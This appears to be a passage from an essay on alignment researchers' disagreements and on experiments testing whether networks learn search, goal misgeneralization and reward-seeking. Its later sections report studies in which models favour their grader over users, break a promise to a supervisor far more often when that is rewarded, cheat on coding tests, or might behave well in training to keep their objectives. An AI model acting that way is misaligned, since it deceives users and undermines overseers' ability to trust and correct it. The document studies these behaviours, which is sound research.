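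Within about 15 minutes, Ngo had identified a crux, a question whose answer would change his mind. It was whether people could safely use AI systems to make faster progress on alignment than they could make themselves. Ngo thought such systems might understand the world much better than people do but be far less inclined to pursue goals in it. Yudkowsky thought that kind of understanding was hard to separate from pursuing goals, and compared the idea to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. When Ngo asked what doing science and taking over the world have in common, Yudkowsky said he hadn't had much luck explaining this to anyone.

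Ngo also asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out AI systems that make dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that it ruled out very little. He thought a system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining a great many shallow patterns. They could therefore have learned little about who was right from one such proof.

The last discussion that MIRI published includes some of the participants' second thoughts. Ngo had asked what Yudkowsky's theory of goal-directed reasoning had successfully predicted, as Newton's theory had predicted Neptune. Yudkowsky objected that his idea was more like probability theory, which people use to organize what they know. Ngo refined his objection without withdrawing it, asking instead whether the idea was well defined enough to predict anything. He said that he endorsed his follow-up comments more than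 his claims in the original debate.

Shah tried to summarize the argument between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and both corrected his summary. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument" because he had chosen his points to answer Ngo's questions and would have made different ones to someone else. Shah strongly agreed with Yudkowsky that plans with a large impact on the world require a worrying kind of reasoning, but he was still more optimistic. He thought partial measures could keep fairly capable systems from causing extinction, systems might acquire good enough goals without much effort, and developers would coordinate to avoid some of the greatest risks. He wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent more time on Ngo's crux.

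Some of the difficulty came from the format. Yudkowsky noticed afterwards that he had come with points to make and Ngo with questions, which made his own replies look evasive. Better organization might have saved some time, but it would not have solved the larger problem, which was that Yudkowsky could not convey the understanding his confidence rested on.

### An experiment in persuasion

A better test of debate would record what people believe before and after it, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in April and May 2023. It recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts in the subject. The eleven sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Over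 eight weeks they read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate fell by a fifth, but many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. To separate the effect of debate from that of news, researchers would need a similar group that followed the news but did not debate.

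A larger tournament in 2022 had ended the same way. Specialists and superforecasters discussed existential risks for four months, and neither side changed the other's views much, according to the abstracts on *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock*, the Wharton profile of a psychologist who worked on both projects. Tetlock and his co-authors suggest that people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed. They may be right, but a careful Bayesian would also have kept the same view if the arguments were familiar or supported both sides about equally.

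Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that each group could summarize the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed about a good deal. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

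Some differences went beyond AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, a question close to the dispute about mesa-optimizers. But most of the sceptics were generalists, so the study is weaker evidence about arguments between alignment researchers.

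Scientists who can run experiments together seem to do somewhat better. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Clark and Tetlock, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had completed joint studies with their opponents. About 34 percent reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated, often because each theory held under different conditions. The survey excluded scholars whose collaborations failed before completion. It also relied on self-reports, and a scholar may find it easier to say that a theory has "evolved" than that it was wrong.

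### Questions that would change people's minds

The 22 participants also looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic by about 5 percent on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

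There is a mathematical reason why good cruxes are rare. Suppose one person gives a catastrophe 25 percent and another gives it 1 percent, and both expect a certain test to come out positive with probability 0.2. A positive result would raise their estimates to 65 and 3 percent, and a negative one would lower them to 15 and 0.5. The expected gap is then

0.2 × 62 + 0.8 × 14.5 = 24 points,

exactly what it was before. This holds whenever the same person has the higher estimate after either result. If a result could reverse their order, the expected gap would be even larger. So two people who agree on how likely each result is can never expect a test to bring them closer together.

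Two researchers can expect an experiment to narrow their disagreement if they predict different results. Suppose the first thinks a positive result is 60 percent likely and the second thinks it is 5 percent likely. A positive result would move their probabilities for the disputed claim to 35 and 10 percent, and a negative one would move them to 10 and about 0.5 percent. The expected gap falls to about 19 points by the first researcher's probabilities and about 10 by the second's. Researchers who want an experiment to end their dispute should therefore look for one whose result they predict differently.

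A question can also be informative for one person without reducing disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues measure this by value of information, which in their work means how much the answer should change a person's belief, not how much it should improve a decision. At least half of each group had a question that was 5 to 10 percent as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will happen. In their example, a person who gives the catastrophe a 25 percent chance gives another event a 20 percent chance. The person's estimate for the catastrophe will fall to 6.2 percent if that event happens and rise to 29.7 percent if it doesn't.

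We can reproduce the score with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is 1 for an even chance and 0 for certainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The person's uncertainty is H(0.25) ≈ 0.811 now, and after the answer it will average

0.2 × H(0.062) + 0.8 × H(0.297) ≈ 0.769.

The question removes 0.042 on average, while the oracle would remove all 0.811, so the question is about 5 percent as informative as the oracle. It could still be useless for a decision, for instance if this person would keep working on AI safety at any estimate above 5 percent.

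The Forecasting Research Institute looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would change their estimates of the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. It wrote 75 questions from the interviews, and eight superforecasters estimated how much the answers would change their own estimates of that risk. The institute then compared 13 of the questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But the best of the 13, about AI causing mass deaths without an effective response, scored 6.3 percent of what an oracle that knew the outcome would score, and the best popular question scored 0.28 percent.

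With so few forecasters, individual results can easily mislead. In this study, experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems had done something like freezing many people's assets or keeping them from voting. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned participants said a series of disasters caused by AI would make them less worried, mainly because society would respond. The institute suggested that the results might differ because the warnings were of different kinds, or because each question had only four to six experts.

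The experts tended to value questions about alignment, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, so an answer that settled one group's doubts might mean little to the other. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people who disagree often divide up the world differently, so a shared list of questions may not fit how either of them thinks. It suggests borrowing another person's breakdown and filling in one's own probabilities. Two alignment researchers could do this with "mesa-optimizer" and might find that they disagree about only one step.

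### Surveys of researchers

Surveys reach more people than debates do, but their samples are rarely representative. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported on about 125 alignment researchers. A critic expected the sample to be full of less involved people whose time was worth little. The organizers replied that they had donated $40 to charity for each 15-minute response, or $160 an hour, and pointed to the organizations represented and the number of funded researchers in the sample.

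*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) aimed to compare safety researchers with other AI researchers and engineers, and to find out which arguments persuaded them. It invited 1,090 people and got 111 responses, a rate of about 10 percent. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, but nonresponse is a bigger problem. If experts were evenly split on whether to worry about a risk, but those who worried were twice as likely to reply, the survey would show a two-to-one majority who worried.

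*Expert Survey* (2025) covered research priorities in AI reliability and security and got 53 responses, fewer than its organizers had hoped. Because the survey was anonymous, the organizers could not check whether respondents had favoured their own research areas. They also suspected that the many machine learning academics in the sample had skewed the results toward topics popular in that field.

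The most recent polls are smaller still. For *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) polled a panel of about 15 people and then readers of an online forum. They called the panel alignment researchers, though it included the blogger Scott Alexander and the philosopher Jeff Sebo. In the comments on *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, a report on polls from the same project, a reader objected that far fewer than half of the field's core researchers work on animal welfare or the risk of astronomical suffering. The organizers agreed that their panel leaned towards the second topic.

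Some of the disagreement in those polls came from the wording. According to *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, people who thought the field neglects non-human suffering tended to compare the attention the issue gets with the moral stakes, while people who disagreed compared it with common opinion, so both groups could have been right. But not every dispute about AI comes from wording. *Why They Disagree*, a study of conversations on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorted the speakers' premises into those about definitions, facts, causes and values, and traced their disagreement about existential risk to the premises about causes.

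None of these samples could establish what most alignment researchers believe, and a single round of answers can't show whether anybody changed their mind. Asking people which arguments persuaded them is a poor substitute, since they may misremember what they used to think or credit an argument they heard after changing their view. The organizers could learn much more by asking the same people every year and defining the terms in the questions.

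### Should the field try to agree?

*Disagreements about alignment* argues that researchers should work deliberately towards agreement on foundations. It calls this "steering" and calls progress within an agenda "rowing". In most sciences rowing is enough, because experiments eventually expose a bad framework. Alignment researchers can't yet test their methods on the systems that worry them most, and they disagree about how much they can learn from today's systems. A team could therefore work successfully within a framework for years without learning whether its foundations are sound. The essay suggests that researchers state their assumptions more clearly, invite outsiders to attack them, and hold conferences about them.

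Soares's experience seems to count against this, but Soares was attempting more than the essay proposes, which is only that researchers agree on what an agenda would contribute if it succeeded. They could do that while disagreeing about how likely it is to succeed. The forecasting study gives some reason to hope they can, since its participants learned to state each other's arguments without adopting each other's conclusions.

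Adam Shimi warned against trying to unite the field around a single paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Researchers could build the paradigm around an abstract idea such as agency, hoping that understanding it would lead to a solution, but that could take decades or even centuries, and AI might not leave that much time. Or they could fix one definition of the problem now, but that might exclude the definition that turns out to matter. Shimi proposed a looser structure, in which researchers state, for each piece of work, what they assume about future AI systems, what they mean by good behaviour, and how they would get that behaviour from those systems.

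Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this structure was itself an attempt to make alignment more paradigmatic, since a field can be more or less paradigmatic. Shimi largely accepted the point. Kokotajlo also found the proposal too abstract and asked what anyone should do differently, because he thought researchers were already careful not to commit to one paradigm too early. Shimi answered that breaking the big research proposals into parts would show where they agree. Another commenter doubted that anyone was calling for a single paradigm, and Shimi admitted hearing the idea only in private conversations.

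A researcher outside effective altruism questioned whether the field really lacks a paradigm. He said he had seen the word "pre-paradigmatic" almost exclusively on forums connected with effective altruism and the related rationalist community, while other people chose a paradigm and designed alignment mechanisms within it. He added that several funders had said they wanted to support pre-paradigmatic work, which gave researchers a reason never to leave that stage. He offered no figures, but funding can plausibly have that effect. His main point also fits Kuhn's view that a paradigm belongs to a particular community. Machine learning researchers may share standards for studying the insides of networks while people on an alignment forum are still debating what an agent is.

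### Shared standards of evidence

Researchers could also agree on how to support a claim without agreeing on whether it is true. Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026) proposes a code of eight principles covering how researchers document a safety claim, who checks it, and how far others may rely on it. The code does not certify that any system is safe. Its central idea is that a claim should have stronger evidence when a mistake would be more severe and harder to reverse. The Bayesian calculation likewise required more confidence for releasing a system than for starting research.

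As a first check on current practice, Navaie coded ten alignment papers for five features.

| Feature | Papers that had it |
| --- | --- |
| Open discussion of remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 |
| Complete reporting | 1 |
| Independent verification | 0 |

None of the ten papers counted as independently verified, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the verification rate extends up to 27.8 percent. Navaie coded the papers alone, although a study of at least 30 papers with a second coder is under way. The measure probably makes the field look worse than it is, because a paper counted as verified only if it cited a replication, audit or outside test of its own central claim, and most papers come out before anyone has had time to do one. Searching later papers for attempts to repeat the results would be a fairer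 test.

Even a field that followed the code perfectly might not settle its foundational questions. Independent teams could confirm how a network behaves and still disagree about whether it has goals, though they would at least agree on the result they were arguing about. A laboratory that was the only one to adopt the code would be at a disadvantage, because it would spend more on each claim than its competitors. Navaie therefore treats adoption as a coordination problem for institutions to solve, for instance by having publication venues and funders score papers against the principles.

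## Experiments on whether trained networks contain mesa-optimizers

Alignment researchers never agreed on what would count as finding a mesa-optimizer. Between 2019 and 2026 they worked instead on related questions they could test, and learned a good deal about networks. By 2026 many of them were worried about something that is not part of the original definition.

### Why a network might learn to search

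Under the 2019 definition, a mesa-optimizer must compare options internally and score them on a mesa-objective "explicitly represented within the system", which may differ from the base objective used in training. Hubinger and colleagues also define a behavioural objective, the goal an ideal observer would infer from what the system does. Arguably even systems that don't optimize, such as bricks, have a behavioural objective, but they have no mesa-objective.

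The main reason *Risks from Learned Optimization* gives for expecting mesa-optimizers is that search works well across varied situations. Training can tune a network's habits directly, or it can produce a search procedure that works out what to do in each new situation. Habits need separate tuning for each kind of situation, but the network has to learn to search only once.

Hubinger and colleagues turn this into a small model. They measure optimization in bits, each of which halves the set of candidate behaviours. Suppose training supplies P bits, and there are N kinds of situation that each require completely different behaviour. It takes f(x) bits of training to produce a network that can do x bits of search in any situation, and training spreads the remaining bits over the N situations. Each situation then gets

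(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and training favours the x that makes this largest. The model leaves f open. If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², for example, the best x is N/2, up to a maximum of 100, where learning to search uses up all the training.

| Kinds of situation | Best amount of search | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
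| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search is hardly worth learning with ten kinds of situation, but with a thousand it does all the optimization. These numbers depend on my choice of f, so they illustrate the argument but aren't evidence for it. The model also assumes that learning to search takes the same amount of training however varied the environment is. Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

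Search can also be a compact way to encode complicated behaviour. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a training process biased towards simple networks might produce a general maze solver from a single maze. A network that has to predict people may also need to reason about how they pursue goals, and could use the same reasoning to pursue goals itself. But a penalty on computing time favours ready-made rules over search, and training that proceeds by small improvements may never reach a search algorithm if a partly formed one doesn't improve performance.

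Hubinger and colleagues gave chess as an example. The best chess programs relied on a hand-written tree search, which explores possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Hubinger and colleagues thought a network that learned to play well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to do something similar internally. But they expected mesa-optimizers mainly in more advanced systems than those of 2019, and warned that without a precise general definition of "optimizer" it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one.

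### Is search the right thing to look for?

In 2020 Matthew Barnett argued that the definition of a mesa-optimizer was too narrow. Hubinger and colleagues had offered humans as an example, with evolution as the process that produced them. But presumably no part of the brain stores an explicit objective for the rest to maximize, so humans would not meet the definition.

A network can also pursue the wrong goal without any search. For example, an agent might earn reward by opening chests, each of which takes a key. If keys are scarce in training, a small network can do well by always heading for the nearest key. If keys were plentiful, it would keep collecting them long after it had enough for every chest, as if it were maximizing keys. Barnett suggested talking about "malign generalization" instead, meaning that a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its intended objective doesn't.

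Shah strongly agreed. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the 2019 sense, but expected them to have this problem anyway. He hoped researchers would not specialize in systems that search explicitly. He added that his agreement was not independent evidence, because Barnett had written the proposal right after talking to him.

The narrow definition still has some merit. If a wall blocks the way to the keys, an agent with only a habit of heading for the nearest key will get stuck, while one that searches can find a way round. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues expected a mesa-optimizer to pursue its objective more reliably in unfamiliar situations. Search may therefore identify the more dangerous cases, even if it does not cover every case.

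Another criticism is that "optimizer" describes how an observer predicts a system, not what is inside it. This idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used "intentional stance" to mean predicting something by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Suppose an agent has solved 20 mazes, taking one of eight possible routes in each. Listing its routes takes 3 bits per maze, or 60 bits. "It takes the shortest route to the door" might need only 20 bits, and it also lets us predict the agent's route through the next maze. For a bottle cap, "it aims to behave like a bottle cap" doesn't shorten the description, because we would still have to describe how bottle caps behave.

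This account explains why attributing goals is useful for some systems and not others, without requiring anyone to examine their internals. It is less helpful for the agent trained in mazes with red doors, because "it heads for doors" and "it heads for red things" are about equally short descriptions of its behavior. To choose between them, we need to test the agent in a maze with blue doors or know something about how the network works.

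### Defining the problem by behaviour

In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Shah and others published experiments on goal misgeneralization, in which a system that behaved well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. The definition does not mention search. In the best-known example, a game agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end whether or not it collected the coin. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) counts this among the famous cases of a model producing the right outputs for the wrong reasons.

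The new definition made the problem much easier to study. People who disagree about what a goal is can still agree that the agent ran past the coin, so this is a good basic statement in Popper's sense. Researchers could also study systems that plainly don't search, and they could try the obvious remedy of training the agent on levels with the coin in other places.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied agents from over 100 training sequences, each made up of one or more tasks, and tested them in over 250 environments unlike those they had trained in. It identifies salient features of the environment as one driver of the agents' behaviour in these new environments. A study on this scale would have been impossible if the researchers had first had to establish whether each agent was running a search.

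But a behavioural definition does not explain why the agent runs to the right. It might have a simple reflex, or it might plan a path to the wall at the end of the level. An agent with the reflex and an agent that plans would behave differently in a level where the only path to the wall starts by going left. The definition is also of little use until somebody finds a situation in which the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour. That was easy with the coin, but it would be much harder with a system that behaves well whenever it is being tested.

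### Looking for search inside networks

Other researchers looked inside networks. They mostly asked whether a network optimizes, looks ahead or plans at all, not whether it has a dangerous objective.

#### Gradient descent in transformers

In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on prompts containing pairs of numbers that followed a simple rule. The rule changed from prompt to prompt, so the network had to work it out from the pairs and apply it to a new input. The researchers found that it did this with something very close to gradient descent, the method people use to train networks.

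Suppose the rule is y = wx for some unknown w. Gradient descent starts with a guess, such as w = 0, and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the squared error on the examples. With a step size of η, the first step gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a new input x is

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx).

An attention layer is the part of a transformer that combines information from different places in the prompt. A simplified one can compute exactly this sum by weighting each yᵢ by the product of xᵢ and x. Later layers can take further steps. If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η is 0.1, the guess for w goes from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2.

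Von Oswald and colleagues called such networks mesa-optimizers. The term fits a network that takes several steps reasonably well, since it searches for a value of w with a low error. A single step is harder to call a search, because it is a fixed formula that never compares two options. It is also debatable whether the network represents its objective explicitly, because the squared error is only implicit in the formula for each step. Even if these networks meet the definition, their objective is to fit a few numbers in a prompt, which is not what worried Hubinger and colleagues.

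#### Look-ahead in a chess network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) notes that such studies used networks trained for research on simple tasks. Jenner and colleagues instead studied the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, which was built to win games. Leela combines this network with a hand-written tree search, but they tested the network alone. It processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move. Even without the tree search, it has a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

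The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, because simple habits were less likely to be enough to solve those. The best line of play in each puzzle is the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move. The network stores separate information for each of the 64 squares, so they could overwrite the information for one square with what the network computes for a slightly different position and see how the output changed.

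The square where the player's second move would end mattered much more than most. Overwriting it in one of the middle layers typically cut the odds of the correct first move by a factor of 6.5, which would lower a probability of 50 percent to 13. The largest effect in each puzzle from overwriting any of 61 other squares would, on average, lower 50 percent only to about 37.

Jenner and colleagues also found a component that often carries information from this future square back to the square of the first move. The component has 4,096 connections between pairs of squares. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, removing only the connection between these two squares was enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less, and removing it had a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. Finally, they trained a probe, a simple model that reads information from a network's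 internal activity, and it identified the player's next move correctly 92 percent of the time.

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead, but not that it searches, because the experiments covered only the best line and a network can follow one promising line without comparing it with others. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) comes closer to showing search. It finds that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and provides evidence that the network considers several lines, though how it does so varies greatly with the position. Neither study isolated an explicit objective that the network uses to score the lines, so the network has been shown to meet only part of the 2019 definition.

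Finding look-ahead also isn't enough to predict what the network will do. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the network "forgets", where it finds the solution partway through its computation but then chooses another move. It tests whether look-ahead fails in these puzzles and concludes that learned priors override it. A network could therefore contain a search that doesn't determine its output.

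#### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network to play it by reward alone, without building in any planning procedure. The network carried information from one step to the next, and it solved more levels when the researchers gave it extra steps to compute before its first move. This suggested it was using the time to plan.

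In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the agent's plans by training probes on the network's internal activity. For each square, the probes read which direction the agent would later step onto it from and which direction it would push a box off it. They showed routes forming inside the network before the agent followed them. By writing a different route into the network, the researchers could make the agent follow that one instead. The routes grew from the boxes and the marked squares at the same time, much as in bidirectional search. Another team traced part of the mechanism and found that when a route runs into an obstacle, the network erases its last few steps, which allows an alternative to develop.

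These agents are probably the clearest case of learned search, because they form plans, revise them and act on them. It is less clear whether they have an explicit objective. The marked squares attract routes, and we could call that an objective or just part of the rule for drawing routes. We could test this by looking for something inside the network that, when changed, makes the same planning machinery take the boxes somewhere else.

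#### Planned rhymes

Language models produce text one piece at a time, but in 2025 researchers at Anthropic found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku considers possible rhymes before it starts a line. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model started the second line, its internal activity represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". Normally it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, and when they inserted the representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word.

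The model therefore plans in the ordinary sense, because it represents a future word and writes towards it. But the experiment does not show that the model meets the 2019 definition. The model might recall rhyming words by association and use the one most strongly associated, without scoring them against an objective.

Experiments since 2019 have found planning in some trained networks, which should have changed the mind of anyone who thought such networks contained only shallow heuristics. But researchers looked where they expected to find planning, in board games, puzzles and rhymes, so these results don't show how common it is. An explicit objective is the hardest part of the definition to test, because nobody has specified what one would look like in a network.

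### Models that try to please their graders

By 2026 many researchers were worried about a goal that was harder to separate from the intended one than in the coin experiment, where they could just move the coin. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model might learn to do what its users and developers want, or whatever it believes the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. More varied training tasks don't solve the problem, because a grader scores those too.

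Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If f is one of the styles, their measure is

gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f and users don't) − (rate of f when users prefer f and the grader doesn't).

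A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the user's. The two preferences have to conflict, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a style may infer that users like it too. The researchers used style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) applied the method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The average gap over 14 coding tests grew from the early to the late stages, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the grader was not involved. The increase was much clearer on some tests than on others.

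They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
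| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version looks more honest than the early one if it believes the grader rewards honesty, and much less honest otherwise. An honesty test could therefore give reassuring or alarming results depending on what the late version believes the grader rewards.

#### How good is the measurement?

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On the other three tests, it wrongly indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute the error to that version having learned its preference less well than the other two, and they expect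 more training data to fix it. The error shrank as they added data, which supports their explanation, but it did not disappear.

The method did better on models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one of the coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, which had seemed to learn cheating less thoroughly, the gap rose only from 2 to 15.

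The o3 results come from a single training run. In the first reported attempt to replicate them on an open model, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not find the effect in Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking may depend on how a developer trains its models. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model might only mean that the documents did not work well on it. One could test for this by deliberately training a version of Olmo to please its grader and checking whether the method detects it.

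Højmark and colleagues also cite tests in which Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

#### Is a reward-seeker a mesa-optimizer?

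Whether a model is reward-seeking depends partly on its internals, since it has to represent its grader and act on beliefs about it, but it does not have to search. Højmark and colleagues test for reward-seeking by changing one of the model's beliefs and observing the effect on its behaviour, so they do not need to find an objective in the network. They do not distinguish between a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal. The second is close to the worst case in the 2019 paper, a mesa-optimizer that behaves well in training so that nobody changes its objective.

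One of the study's co-authors, Meinke (2026), later distinguished reward-seeking from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, because the two are often confused. Reward hacking means getting a high reward by doing something the designers did not intend. A boat in a racing game that learned to spin in circles for points was reward hacking, although it had no concept of reward. A model that considers cheating on a coding test, expects the grader to notice, and therefore solves the problem properly is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. Someone who looked only at behaviour would worry about the boat but miss the model's reward-seeking.

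Meinke thinks current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. That may be right for the most heavily trained models, but the Olmo 3 result is a reason not to assume it's true of all of them.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

If researchers knew which kinds of training produce reward-seeking, they could try to prevent it instead of only measuring it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to replace arguments about these pressures with measurements that people on different sides of the debate can compare.

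*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a similar approach with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. In a simple case, suppose a share p of a model's responses have some trait. Training multiplies the weight of responses with the trait by w₁ and of those without it by w₀, and w̄ is the average of these factors over all responses. The share then changes by

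p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀)/w̄.

If 10 percent of responses mention the grader, and training multiplies the weight of those responses by 1.2 and leaves the others unchanged, their share rises to about 11.8 percent. If no response has the trait, it can't spread, however much reward it would earn.

The equation does not require the trait to cause the higher reward. *Trait Hitchhiking* demonstrates this with a small artificial policy in which reward depended only on the quality of an action. The trait only tended to accompany quality, but the equation still tracked the trait's spread very well. Reward-seeking could therefore become more common because it helps a model score well, or because it accompanies something else that does.

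*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that variety in training may also make reward-seeking more likely, based on a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out less likely. A simpler calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose there are 100 rounds of training, split equally between tasks, and each round multiplies the weight of every strategy that worked by 1.2. A habit that works on only one task gains weight only in that task's rounds, while a general strategy, such as reward-seeking, gains weight in every round. The general strategy's weight relative to each habit grows by a factor of about 9,000 with two tasks and about 13 million with ten. If the general strategy started out a million times rarer than each habit, it would still be rarer after training on two tasks but more common after training on ten.

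This resembles the 2019 argument that varied environments favour search. It also complicates the remedy for goal misgeneralization. Varying the coin's position teaches an agent that running right isn't enough, but training a language model on a wider range of graded tasks may teach it to think about the grader.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favor about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. If that is right, researchers who test only for reward-seeking could miss the others, much as researchers who tested only for search could have missed the agent that collects keys.

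### Did researchers need to settle the question?

Barnett's objection made it less important to know whether networks contain mesa-optimizers when deciding whether to study unintended goals, though it did not settle whether they do. In the example of the two agendas, if unintended goals arise without search, agenda A might be worth 80 instead of 20 when networks contain no mesa-optimizers. A is then never worse than B, so a Bayesian would see no practical value in testing for mesa-optimizers before choosing A. For a team in this position, further argument about search stopped affecting the decision in 2020 if Barnett persuaded the team, and in 2022 if the team was waiting for experiments.

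Other decisions still depended on the answer. A team can find and inspect a network's objective only if the network has one, and the evidence for explicit objectives is much weaker than the evidence for look-ahead. Hubinger and colleagues also suggested keeping AI systems' tasks narrow to make mesa-optimizers less likely. That would make the systems much less useful, so it matters whether training on varied tasks produces mesa-optimizers. Experiments can help with both decisions, but more debate about the word "optimizer" probably can't.

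Some teams now choose their research on grounds other than whether networks contain mesa-optimizers. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo Research moved its main effort from testing current models for scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, to studying whether and how scheming will arise in future models. Its two central questions are whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. A team could work on both questions without deciding whether a model runs an internal search.

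The Bayesian calculation explains well why researchers could stop arguing, but only once somebody had thought of malign generalization. A team that spent 2019 refining its credence in mesa-optimizers would not have thought of it that way. Critical rationalism better explains how the idea arose, because Barnett and Shah criticized the question rather than the likely answer. It also explains the coin experiment well, because moving the coin refuted the definite claim that the agent goes wherever the coin is.

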